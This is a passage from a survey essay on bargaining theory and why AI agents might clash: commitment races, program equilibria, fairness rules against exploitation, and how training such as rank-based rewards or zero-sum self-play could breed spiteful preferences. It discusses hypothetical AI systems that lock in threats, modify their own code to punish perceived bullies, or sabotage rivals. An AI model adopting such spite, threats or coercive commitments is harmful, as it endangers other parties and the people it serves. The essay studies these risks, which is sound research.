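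Crawford showed that rational bargainers may fail to agree in this model. When commitments are unlikely to hold, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, because unreliable commitments make aggressive demands safer. If A and B each have an independent one in ten chance of being unable to retreat, both get stuck only one time in a hundred. Nine times in a hundred, A gets stuck while B is free to give way.

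Real negotiators often can't predict how much they would lose by backing down. Dutta's example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When they announced their incompatible demands, neither knew which side the public would support. Hazare then won so large a following that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by backing down. The government had less to lose and gave way.

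Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a starker result, which Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory of conflict. Each side can attempt a commitment at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability $q < 1$. Neither side has private information. Both sides attempt to commit and demand the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. They fight whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability $q^2$.

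In the data centre dispute, the most that an uncommitted agent without spite would concede is 80 units. Suppose that attempts to lock in this demand succeed half the time, and that the agents split evenly if both attempts fail. The possibilities for A, before the cost of an attempt, are:

| | If B makes no attempt | If B makes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no attempt | 50 | 35 |
| A makes an attempt | 65 | 42.5 |

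A does better by attempting a commitment whatever B does, as long as the attempt uses up less than 7.5 units. B is in the same position, so they both try, fight one time in four and expect at most 42.5 units each. Both would gain by agreeing not to attempt commitments, but Baliga and Sjöström regard these attempts as part of the bargaining itself, so they assume that A and B can't make such an agreement.

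In the 1750s, for example, the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to lay claim to disputed territory. Neither wanted a war, but local commanders took actions that their governments hadn't foreseen, the forces clashed, and neither side could back down.

In this kind of model, making war more destructive can make it more likely. Baliga and Sjöström find that this happens when the cost of attempting a commitment varies and each side knows only its own. As Fearon showed, more destructive conflicts widen the range of possible deals, but that also gives each side more to gain from a successful commitment. If a fight left each agent in the data centre dispute with 10 units instead of 20, for example, an uncommitted agent would concede up to 90 units. The danger of a fight wouldn't deter an agent from attempting a commitment, because once its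 counterpart has locked in the highest possible demand, giving way is worth no more than fighting.

This depends on the agents being able to raise their demands. If 60 units were the only demand they could lock in, a more destructive fight would make them more cautious. If a fight left each agent with 10 units, an agent would gain from locking in only if the other's chance of locking in were below one quarter, instead of one third.

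### Can a greedy demand backfire?

Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 result also depends on the assumption that a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever the other side demands. Dutta questioned this because the more one side demands, the less the other gets by giving way, and so the more likely it is to stick to its own demand.

Suppose B has demanded 60 units, and for each unit it retreats, it also loses reputation worth one unit. If A demands 50, B can retreat by 10 and end up with 50 − 10 = 40, which is better than a fight. If A demands 70, B would have to retreat by 30 and would end up with 30 − 30 = 0, so it fights. B's demand becomes a binding commitment because A demands too much.

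In Dutta's 2011 model, the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the prize is worth, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. But if the cost can only be either zero or more than the prize is worth, as in Crawford's model, there is always an equilibrium in which the bargainers may fail to agree.

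An AI agent that is protecting its reputation has some room to back down, so its counterpart has a reason to keep demands moderate. An agent that runs unchangeable code cannot back down, which puts it closer to the all-or-nothing case.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends the analysis to negotiations that can continue indefinitely. If neither side backs down, both make new demands in the next round. Backing down costs a bargainer more the further they retreat from their demand. In every equilibrium that Dutta considers, the parties eventually agree on a split that divides the whole prize, though the delay may be costly. They agree immediately if they would always abandon an equilibrium for another that is better for both, which Dutta thinks is a reasonable assumption for bargainers who know each other well. In some equilibria with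 delay, they start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but they depend on the assumption that a failed round leads only to another round. In the data centre dispute, a failed round could lead to sabotage, which may leave nothing to split.

### Pretending to be inflexible

An agent may gain from a commitment it hasn't made if others suspect it has. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each side has some chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. The other bargainers are rational and lose value by waiting. They prove that the rational bargainers imitate the obstinate ones and then wait for each other to give in. If each side has only one obstinate demand to imitate, this war of attrition has a single equilibrium.

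Schlegel and Sun illustrate the model with a rug that is worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. A stubborn seller insists on $10,000, and a stubborn buyer on $4,000. Whoever gives in gains $2,000 from the sale, while the other gains $8,000. If each hour of waiting costs each side 3 percent of what it stands to gain, then in equilibrium a side that might be stubborn has about a 1 percent chance of giving in each hour. That chance makes the other side indifferent between giving in now and waiting another hour, because the delay costs it $60 (3 percent of $2,000) and a 1 percent chance of an extra $6,000 is also worth $60.

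A rational buyer or seller therefore expects to gain only $2,000, the same as from giving in at once. At a price of $7,000, each would have gained $5,000. The expected loss of $3,000 each comes from delay, even though both may be willing to compromise. If both are stubborn, the sale never happens.

Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become extremely rare, because the side in the weaker position then gives in almost immediately. The rug example is an exception because the two sides are exactly matched. Bargainers are in a stronger position when they are more patient, are more likely to be obstinate, or demand less.

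*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports laboratory experiments based on the model, in which participants imitated obstinate bargainers, roughly as the theory predicts. If AI agents did the same, a few inflexible systems could make many flexible ones harder to bargain with.

Software agents might also escape this kind of waiting game in a way that people can't. Schlegel and Sun consider a buyer that can verifiably forget how long the haggling has lasted, which an AI agent might do by running in trusted hardware that deletes its memories. The buyer never becomes more convinced that the seller is stubborn, so it has no reason to change its behaviour over time. In an equilibrium they describe, the buyer keeps offering $4,000 and the seller gives in. But the buyer is again gaining an advantage by becoming less flexible, and in their example only the buyer can forget.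 If the seller could forget too, each side could try to hold out in the same way.

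## Why might agents that can verify each other's commitments still clash?

In most of the models so far, an agent either locks in a demand or stays flexible. AI agents may also be able to condition their commitments on each other's. Such commitments can solve some well-known cooperation problems, but they help much less when the agents disagree about which deal to make.

### Programs that read each other

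Suppose A and B have agreed to split the 100 units evenly, and each can now honour the agreement or secretly sabotage the other's machines. The table gives the results, with A's units first.

| | B honours the deal | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the deal | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A sabotages | 70, 10 | 20, 20 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by sabotaging, and the same is true for B. So both sabotage, and each gets 20 units instead of 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated.

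Now suppose each agent leaves the decision to a computer program that can read the other agent's program before acting. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that a very short program solves the dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each agent gets 50 units. If B submits anything else, A's program sabotages, and B gets at most 20. Neither agent gains by changing its program alone, so they cooperate even though they meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

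People make conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other is also bound. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. Since nobody gains by undercutting a shop that will match the cut, all the sellers can charge what a monopolist would, which benefits them at their customers' expense.

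Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. Researchers have designed sturdier programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use mathematical proofs about what a counterpart will do. These programs can cooperate with differently written ones but never with one that defects. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its counterpart's code and copies the result. It occasionally cooperates without running the code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

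### Why this doesn't settle how to split a surplus

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, in any game, programs that read each other can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Each program specifies the actions that everyone is supposed to take and a punishment for any player that submits a different program. Economists had similar results for repeated games, where the fear of future punishment deters players from deviating, but programs can support these outcomes in a single encounter.

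The data centre dispute therefore has an equilibrium for every split in the bargaining range, as in Di Giovanni and Clifton's theorem about disclosure, and the result doesn't indicate which equilibrium the agents will choose. Sturdier programs don't solve this problem. Even if A's program can prove exactly what B's will do, it may prove that B's program will fight for 60 units.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, warns against treating collective action problems and bargaining problems alike. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on the outcome they want and lack only a way to reach it, so better commitment technology may be enough. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent that wants a different deal and may have the same technology.

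### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents in this position may rush to commit. The argument is about consequentialists, which choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone else's bad behavior is the reason its options are bad. Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever agent commits first can dictate terms to the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

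Committing first helps an agent only if its counterpart knows about the commitment when making its own. If A locks in a demand for 60 units on Monday, and B does the same on Tuesday without knowing about A's demand, A gains nothing from committing earlier. Accurately predicting a commitment can have the same effect as seeing it, so an agent might even weaken its position by thinking too much about its counterpart.

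In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. When the systems meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

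Both solutions give an even split in the data centre dispute because the agents are in identical positions. But suppose B has no use for more than 60 units. The Nash solution is still 50–50. A could gain at most 80 − 20 = 60 units, while B could now gain at most 60 − 20 = 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore divides the gains from peace in the ratio 60 to 40, which leaves A with 56 units and B with 44.

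If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, A demands 56 units and B demands 50. Each sees the other as a bully, and they lose 60 units fighting over a difference of 6. This is a normative disagreement, in which agents follow different but defensible standards of a fair deal. The clash depends on each agent having the standard that favours it, since if they swapped standards, their demands would leave 6 units to spare.

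Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems may commit while they are still ignorant, because each benefits from committing sooner, although they would benefit collectively from learning more first. Kokotajlo adds that AI systems might be more prone to this than people, since an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against or have less of a reputation to protect. People also make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no authority above them.

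Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. The argument requires that agents can bind themselves before they learn what others have done, and that waiting puts them at a disadvantage.

### Three ways out, and how they can fail

DiGiovanni's later essay *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) examines why waiting might be a disadvantage. It assumes that the agents can make fully credible conditional commitments and have no private information, and considers three ways they might make their demands compatible. DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods is guaranteed to prevent clashes, not that clashes are inevitable or that it is always rational to risk one.

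The simplest way to avoid a clash is for B to read A's program before choosing its own. Suppose A registers its program on a server that both agents trust. B can look up what A demands and ask for the rest. But A can anticipate this and write a program that demands 50 units if B commits without looking, and 70 if B looks first. An agent that looks probably intends to adapt to what it finds, so A expects the higher demand to succeed.

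If B looks, it gets 30 units for certain. If it commits to demanding 50 without looking, it gets 50 if A's program accepts and 20 if they fight. This gamble is better for B on average if the chance of acceptance is above one third. A can create the same dilemma without such a clause in its program, by monitoring the server and locking in a high demand as soon as B looks.

B could also commit without looking, but to a program that backs down when the demands clash. For example, it might demand 60 units and, if A's demand is incompatible, take whatever A leaves, as long as this is at least 21. But A then has reason to write a program that demands 79 units from any counterpart that backs down, and 50 from any that doesn't. B would end up with 21 units because its program backs down. If B foresees this, it may choose a program that doesn't, and A may do the same for the same reason.

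The agents are then playing another game of chicken, in which submitting a program that adapts is like staying flexible and submitting one that doesn't is like locking in a demand. DiGiovanni notes that some programs avoid this problem by renegotiating only with counterparts that haven't raised their demands in response. These are examples of safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off.

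Finally, the agents might coordinate without reading each other's programs. Two identical agents with identical information will make the same choice, so if one asks for 50 units, the other will too. Under acausal decision theories, an agent can take this link into account even if it has no causal influence on its counterpart. If A and B both think this way and know that they are similar enough, each can ask for 50 units and be confident that the other will do the same. Neither would have to wait for the other to commit, whereas B does wait when it reads A's program first.

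DiGiovanni argues that agents can rely on their similarity to avoid a clash only if the whole process that leads from their evidence to their choice of program matches, not just their decision theory. A and B might model the dispute differently, or take different shortcuts in calculations that are too long to do exactly. They might also have different evidence. For example, if A has mostly dealt with agents that gave way and B hasn't, A may ask for more than B expects.

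DiGiovanni's 2023 essay also questions whether competition would make agents converge on a single best way to bargain, since what works best depends on the counterparts an agent has met. The decision theories are also unfinished. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of one of them, the theory's creators haven't explained how an agent should calculate what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer.

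### Would rational agents be in equilibrium?

Much bargaining theory assumes that agents are in a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. If this were true of the lock-in game, clashes would be limited. The agents might still fight one time in nine, as in the symmetric equilibrium, but mistaken expectations that the other would stay flexible wouldn't lead them both to lock in.

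DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is too strong for AI agents that can make conditional commitments. Each agent is likely to be unsure which program its counterpart will choose, because there are so many possible programs. An agent may also prefer to stay unsure. If B looks at A's program and settles for 30 units, both agents are giving their best response, but B might have done better by not looking. DiGiovanni isn't aware of any standard argument for predicting Nash equilibrium that explicitly addresses this incentive not to look.

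Defenders of the assumption can reply that rational agents learn. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational players who repeatedly observe each other's behaviour end up close to a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni responds that one agent's data about another may be a poor guide to the dispute at hand. The other agent has probably revised the beliefs behind its earlier decisions, and it may have made those decisions when the stakes were much lower or when courts could enforce agreements.

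The strength of this reply probably depends on how often the agents bargain. Eliaz (2003) notes in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* that economists often interpret a Nash equilibrium as a steady state in which players have correct expectations of each other. AI agents that make thousands of small trades a day could plausibly reach such a state. It is harder to see how two agents could form correct expectations before a single dispute over something vital.

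Defenders can also argue that a rational agent can predict another by imagining itself in the other's position. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that this assumes there is only one rational choice. In the lock-in game, for example, an agent could reasonably lock in or stay flexible, depending on what it believes about its counterpart. DiGiovanni expects several clusters of rational agents, whose members can predict others in their own cluster but not agents outside it.

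There is no agreed standard for what a player should believe about others' choices. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* describes an argument by Kadane and Larkey that players should maximise their expected utility given their beliefs about what others will do, and that no principle of Bayesian rationality determines what those beliefs should be. DiGiovanni similarly recommends asking what AI agents would plausibly believe about each other and working out what they would do as a result. DiGiovanni also points out that people routinely depart from the equilibrium model, even in simple games.

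These objections make it hard to be confident that rational agents won't clash, but they don't show that clashes would be common. Mistaken beliefs can also make agents too cautious. If A and B each overestimate the chance that the other will lock in, both stay flexible and split the units evenly.

### A rule that makes greedy demands unprofitable

Some people are more optimistic because they think an agent can discourage greedy demands without committing first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if its counterpart also does worse than under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose A thinks 50 units each is fair, but B thinks it deserves 56. A might agree to take 44 units as long as B takes no more than 49, which leaves 7 unused. B gains nothing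 from a self-serving idea of fairness, and the agents avoid a fight.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side should get what the other considers its fair share. In the dispute between the two standards of fairness, A would then get 50 units and B would get 44, so they would waste 6 units instead of 60. Another commenter pointed out that an agent's own share would no longer depend on what it claims is fair for its counterpart, so it could be as ungenerous as it liked without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version avoids this weakness by making the counterpart slightly worse off with each step away from the fair deal.

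Yudkowsky later described a rule that works even if B makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A responds to an unfair demand at random, and accepts just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. Suppose 50 units each is fair and B demands 60. If A accepts with probability $p$ and otherwise fights, B expects

$$60p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 40p$$

units. This is less than 50 if $p$ is below 3/4, so A accepts with a probability just under 3/4. The greater the demand, the less often A accepts:

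| B demands | A accepts with probability just under | B expects just under | A expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6/7 | 50 | 41 |
| 60 | 3/4 | 50 | 35 |
| 70 | 3/5 | 50 | 26 |
| 80 | 1/2 | 50 | 20 |

For any demand below 80, A does better under this rule than by always fighting, and B has no reason to ask for more than 50 if it knows about the rule. The rule also allows for honest disagreement, since the agents still make a deal about six times in seven if B sincerely believes it should get 55 units.

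Supporters of the rule apply it to threats and ultimatums generally. In a game of chicken, for example, the fair outcome might be worth 2 points to each driver, while winning gains 5 and a crash loses 100. If one driver has thrown out the steering wheel, a driver following the rule swerves about 97 percent of the time, so the committed driver averages slightly less than 2 points and would have done better to cooperate. Supporters would respond the same way to an opponent that cannot adapt, because otherwise agents could gain by making themselves unable to adapt.

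If this works, A responds in the same way whether it hears about B's demand before or after settling on its own policy. A similar idea underlies updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned what its counterpart had done. An ordinary agent that finds B committed to 60 units gives way, because 40 is better than 20. An updateless agent might refuse, because a policy of giving way would have encouraged B to make the demand. Such an agent wouldn't need to rush into a commitment to protect itself.

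### What if the demand came before the rule?

Yudkowsky's rule deters B only if B takes it into account. DiGiovanni points out that B may commit without knowing A's policy. Suppose B thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A will give way to a demand for 60 units and a 10 percent chance that A will fight. B expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 units, so it locks in the demand. It then discovers that A follows the rule. B regrets its commitment but can't undo it, and the agents fight one time in four.

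A refuses to adapt its policy to B's demands because it fears exploitation. B may ignore A's policy for the same reason, so A can't count on B to adapt. According to DiGiovanni, the rule can guarantee peace only if virtually all capable bargainers adopt it, or if the counterpart chooses its policy in response to the rule. DiGiovanni finds both assumptions implausible.

Agents that follow the rule also have to accept unfair demands less often when more of the other agents are easy to exploit. Suppose B can't tell in advance which of its counterparts follow the rule and which always give way to a demand for 60 units. If 10 percent always give way, the demand is unprofitable only if the rest accept it less than 72 percent of the time, instead of 75. If half always give way, the rest have to accept less than half the time. Once more than three quarters always give way, demanding 60 pays even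 if the rest always fight. A comment under Yudkowsky's 2013 post makes a similar point, that the penalty for unfair demands has to outweigh what an agent could gain from a few exploitable counterparts.

Some agents might refuse to take part in a peaceful procedure even if they understood it. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system called Clippy, whose goals conflict with ours, negotiating with a well-intentioned one called Friendly. They could agree to step down gradually from their preferred deals, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2013. But Clippy thinks Friendly will back down anyway, and worries that Friendly will demand more once there is no danger of a destructive fight, so it opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy hadn't taken part.

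DiGiovanni accepts that updateless agents might avoid careless commitments. Kokotajlo's two systems, for instance, might not have gone to war if their only mistake had been overlooking the other standard of fairness. But if both agents refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are in effect choosing at the same time, as in an ordinary game of chicken. They could still make incompatible demands if they started with different beliefs about each other. An updateless agent might also struggle to convince others that it is updateless.

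The optimists' case is therefore strongest when agents can publish their policies before their counterparts commit. Even an agent that can't do this is much safer following the rule than always refusing when it faces a locked-in demand for 60 units. Like the optimists, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than greedy ones, but thinks the usual arguments for this are stated too confidently.

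### Making overlapping demands less destructive

In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Knight Lee (2025) offered a solution for agents that commit without seeing each other's demands. Lee argued that they have no real need to hurry, because an agent could avoid looking at its counterpart's commitment, think for as long as it needed and commit only when ready.

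In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, agents can also avoid learning about each other's commitments. If A does this until it can make a more sophisticated commitment, B has less reason to commit to a high demand early, because the demand can't influence A. But this is risky, because B might also avoid learning about A's commitments.

Lee also proposed that the penalty for incompatible demands should depend on how much they overlap. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49 percent that the other takes, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The second penalty is meant to discourage bluffing. Without it, an agent that demanded 70 percent would get 70 from a timid counterpart and still keep 49 against a firm one, so it would lose nothing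 by trying.

In the data centre dispute, the formula leaves each agent with $50 - 3k$ units if both demand $50 + k$. If both demand 55 units, each gets 35, which is much better than a fight. If both demand 60, each gets 20, the same as in a fight, and higher demands leave them worse off than a fight would. The scheme therefore works only if the demands are nearly compatible. Lee expected superintelligent agents to make nearly compatible demands, because they would understand each other's biases well.

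In a note added on 13 April 2025, Lee put the chance that the solution works at only 75 percent, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally predict its counterpart accurately enough to become vulnerable to the counterpart's threats. Three days later, Lee reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give way to any counterpart that had committed to an ultimatum before learning of the exception. The agent might see no downside, since the exception prevents some fights and can't have encouraged ultimatums from agents that didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, they again have an incentive to rush into ultimatums before learning about each other's policies.

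Lee still thought that graded penalties might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. The person who proposed the pie scheme did so again in a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 model, but no longer believed the other claims in the original post.

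## How could training produce conflict-prone preferences, and can it be changed?

Few developers would deliberately train an AI system to be spiteful, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and an agent that values harming others may score well. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. Harming a rival may directly improve an agent's score, or visible spite may win concessions from other agents. An agent may also copy spite from people, or learn to punish for good reasons and keep punishing when those reasons no longer apply.

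Much of the theory comes from models in evolutionary biology and economics, where reproductive success corresponds to the training score. In these models, a spiteful trait can spread even if it leaves everyone worse off. Clifton suggests that similar pressures could appear in AI training.

### Rewarding rank instead of score

Suppose A and B have 10 points each, and A can give up 1 point to make B lose 3. That would leave A with 9 and B with 7, putting A in the lead. If a developer rewards each agent for its own points, A learns to leave B alone, but if the developer keeps only the higher-scoring agent, A survives by harming B. An agent that always tries to maximise its lead over one rival behaves as if it had a spite weight of 1, which in the data centre dispute was enough to rule out every deal but an even split.

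This incentive weakens as more agents compete. Suppose each agent meets every other once, and A gives up 1 point each time to make its opponent lose 3. Among three agents, A loses 2 points and each rival loses 3, so A still gets ahead. Among four, everyone loses 3. Among ten, A loses 9 and falls to last place. Smead and Forber (2019) give the general condition in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*. If a spiteful agent loses $c$ to make its opponent lose $h$, spite improves its relative position only when the number of agents is below $h/c + 1$.

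The biologist William Hamilton concluded that this kind of spite hardly matters in nature, because a population small enough to favour it would probably die out. Smead and Forber tested this by simulating populations that could grow, shrink or go extinct. Spiteful populations did tend to die out when the environment could support few individuals, and harmless behaviour usually prevailed when it could support many. At intermediate capacities, spite often spread and lasted, provided that harming others only slightly reduced the spiteful individual's own fitness. A developer can keep a small pool of agents running indefinitely, so extinction does not protect against spite in AI training.

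In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) show in a model that spite can take over a population of any size when selection depends on who does better in each encounter. The lock-in game from earlier shows why. An agent that always locks in a demand for 60 units beats a flexible agent 60 to 40 and ties at 20 with another of its own kind, so it never does worse than its opponent. If a developer selected agents for their average number of units, the share that lock in would settle at one third. But if the developer instead replaced the loser of each match with a copy of the winner, every agent would end up locking in and getting 20 units instead of the 50 it could have had.

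Giving one-on-one comparisons even a small weight in the measure of success can make fighting much more common. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 individuals that either fought over a resource or gave way. When only average payoffs counted, 667 ended up as fighters. When one-on-one results made up a tenth of the measure, 815 did, and when they made up a fifth, all 1,000 did.

Tournaments between AI agents can also reward agents for harming their opponents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to secretly deduct 100 points from their opponent without losing any themselves. A player has no reason to do this if prizes are proportional to points, but if prizes depend on rank, the player should always do it and should even give up a few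 points for the chance. Oesterheld suspects that this problem has been minor in past tournaments, because a simple Prisoner's Dilemma offers no way to hurt an opponent without losing many points, but he expects more opportunities in complex games. Having many entrants weakens the incentive, but less so if only two of them have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other.

Prizes for rank can also encourage risk-seeking, another conflict-prone preference. If only the top three entrants win anything, a strategy with a 10 percent chance of first place and a 90 percent chance of last may be better than one that reliably finishes between tenth and twentieth.

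Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so harming an opponent can't improve its rank. But each entrant then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable. The incentive to harm opponents could also return if outsiders combined the two rankings and treated the overall leader as the real winner.

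### Spite that wins concessions

Selecting agents only for their own results can still favor spite. Suppose A and B run competing factories, and the price of their product is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both care only about profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If A instead has a spite weight of one third and B knows this, B expects A to produce more to hurt it, so B cuts back. A makes 4.8 units, B makes 3.6 and the price falls to 3.6. The table gives the profits, with A's first.

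| | B has no spite | B has a spite weight of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A has no spite | 16.0, 16.0 | 13.0, 17.3 |
| A has a spite weight of 1/3 | 17.3, 13.0 | 13.5, 13.5 |

A earns more by being spiteful, whatever B's preference is, and the same is true for B. Selection for profit therefore makes both agents spiteful, and their profits fall from 16 to 13.5.

This is an instance of a result from Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*. Suppose each agent $i$ chooses a level of effort $x_i$ and earns $x_i(m + kx_j - x_i)$, where $m$ is a positive constant and $k$ measures how the other agent's effort affects its earnings. If the agents can see each other's preferences, the stable weight on the other agent's earnings is

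$$\frac{k}{2-k}$$

For the two factories, $k$ is −1, so the stable weight is −1/3, which is spite. If each agent's effort helped the other, with $k = 1/2$, the stable weight would be +1/3, and selection would favour altruism, because an agent works harder when it knows that its partner wants it to do well.

Both results depend on the agents knowing each other's preferences. If B didn't know that A was spiteful, it would keep making 4 units. A would still overproduce and earn about 15.6 instead of 16. In the working paper *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information.

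Spite also gains an agent nothing against an opponent that knows about it but refuses to adapt. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added to Possajennikov's model agents that always take the same action. Spite and altruism were then no longer the only stable outcomes. If agents are penalized even slightly more for working out the best response to each opponent than for following a fixed rule, the fixed rule wins, and agents behave as selfish ones would.

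However, a fixed rule suits only one game. DiGiovanni and colleagues also simulated agents that played two different games and received a penalty for each separate rule they used. When this penalty was large enough, a single general preference did better than a set of rules, and spite or altruism could evolve again. If one game strongly favoured spite and the other weakly favoured altruism, the population became spiteful even when the first game made up only about a tenth of play. When the stronger game favoured altruism instead, the population became altruistic in the same way.

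A language model has to handle many different tasks, so the simulation with several games is probably the better guide. If so, a few fiercely competitive training environments could affect how a model treats others everywhere. But it is unclear how large a penalty a neural network incurs for a separate habit, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties in their simulations might seem unrealistically large. They also assume that the agents know each other's preferences.

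Other models suggest that selection can favour fairness. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of players learning to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When both players adjusted their strategies to increase their own payoffs, only about 6 percent of pairs ended up cooperating. When one of them instead tried to raise the joint payoff and keep the two payoffs similar, most pairs cooperated. When these ways of learning competed, selfish learning won if players changed their way of learning about as often as their strategies, but it usually lost if they changed it much less often. So a developer who selects agents for each agent's own long-run results in repeated dealings might end up with cooperative ones.

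### Spite towards outsiders

Spite spreads more easily if agents spare their own kind. Smead and Forber simulated individuals that harmed only those with a different strategy. These individuals took over in at least 89 percent of runs when they could recognise their own kind perfectly and harming others did little damage to themselves. When they had to rely on signals that others could also send, they dominated for long periods but were sometimes displaced by individuals that harmed no one.

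Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, found that generosity within a group and spite towards a rival group can be stable together. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, modelled players who make worse offers to players unlike themselves and demand more from them. As this prejudice grew stronger, spite jumped from uncommon to dominant at a single threshold.

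Macé and colleagues expect a similar pressure in AI training if agents compete in groups and the developer selects the groups that do best relative to the others. Copies of the same model might recognise each other easily, which would make their situation more like the simulations with perfect recognition.

### Copying people and overgeneralising

Suppose a developer trains an agent to imitate human negotiators, some of whom walk away from good deals to punish a rival. An agent that values punishment would imitate these negotiators well, so training may produce such an agent.

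Records of what people did may not reveal why they did it. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) studied people who reject low offers even though this leaves both players with nothing. Some of them shared fairly when they had complete control over the money, which suggests that they cared about fairness. Others were spiteful. A model that learns only from the rejections has no data to distinguish the two motives.

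People also tend to think negotiations are more zero-sum than they are, so they overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense. Macé and colleagues point out that a model could learn this mistake too. Clifton adds that an AI system trying to infer what people want might mistake such biases for preferences and become more willing to fight than people would endorse.

An agent could also become spiteful because it learned in training to punish but not when to stop. Suppose agents learn to cooperate by threatening to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, nobody betrays anyone, so the punishment never happens and training can't moderate it. After release, the agent might mistake a hardware fault for sabotage and start punishing forever. Macé and colleagues also suggest that a simple desire to punish might be easier to learn than a way of calculating which punishments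 would deter.

Narrow training can have broad effects on a language model's personality. For example, when Lulla and colleagues trained models on 36 questionnaire answers typical of a manipulative person, the models' scores for psychopathy also rose.

### How closely does current training match?

Some developers already train language models on zero-sum games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models' reasoning by having each one play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, with 1 point for a win and minus 1 for a defeat. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science.

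*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 more games of this kind. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from a larger model's play and then played against itself, and its average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9 percent. The benefits grew with the variety of games, which gives developers a reason to add more.

Zero-sum games don't reward spite over selfishness, but they don't discourage it either. If A gains $x$ points, B loses $x$. An agent with a spite weight of $a$ therefore values the result at

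$$x - a(-x) = (1+a)x$$

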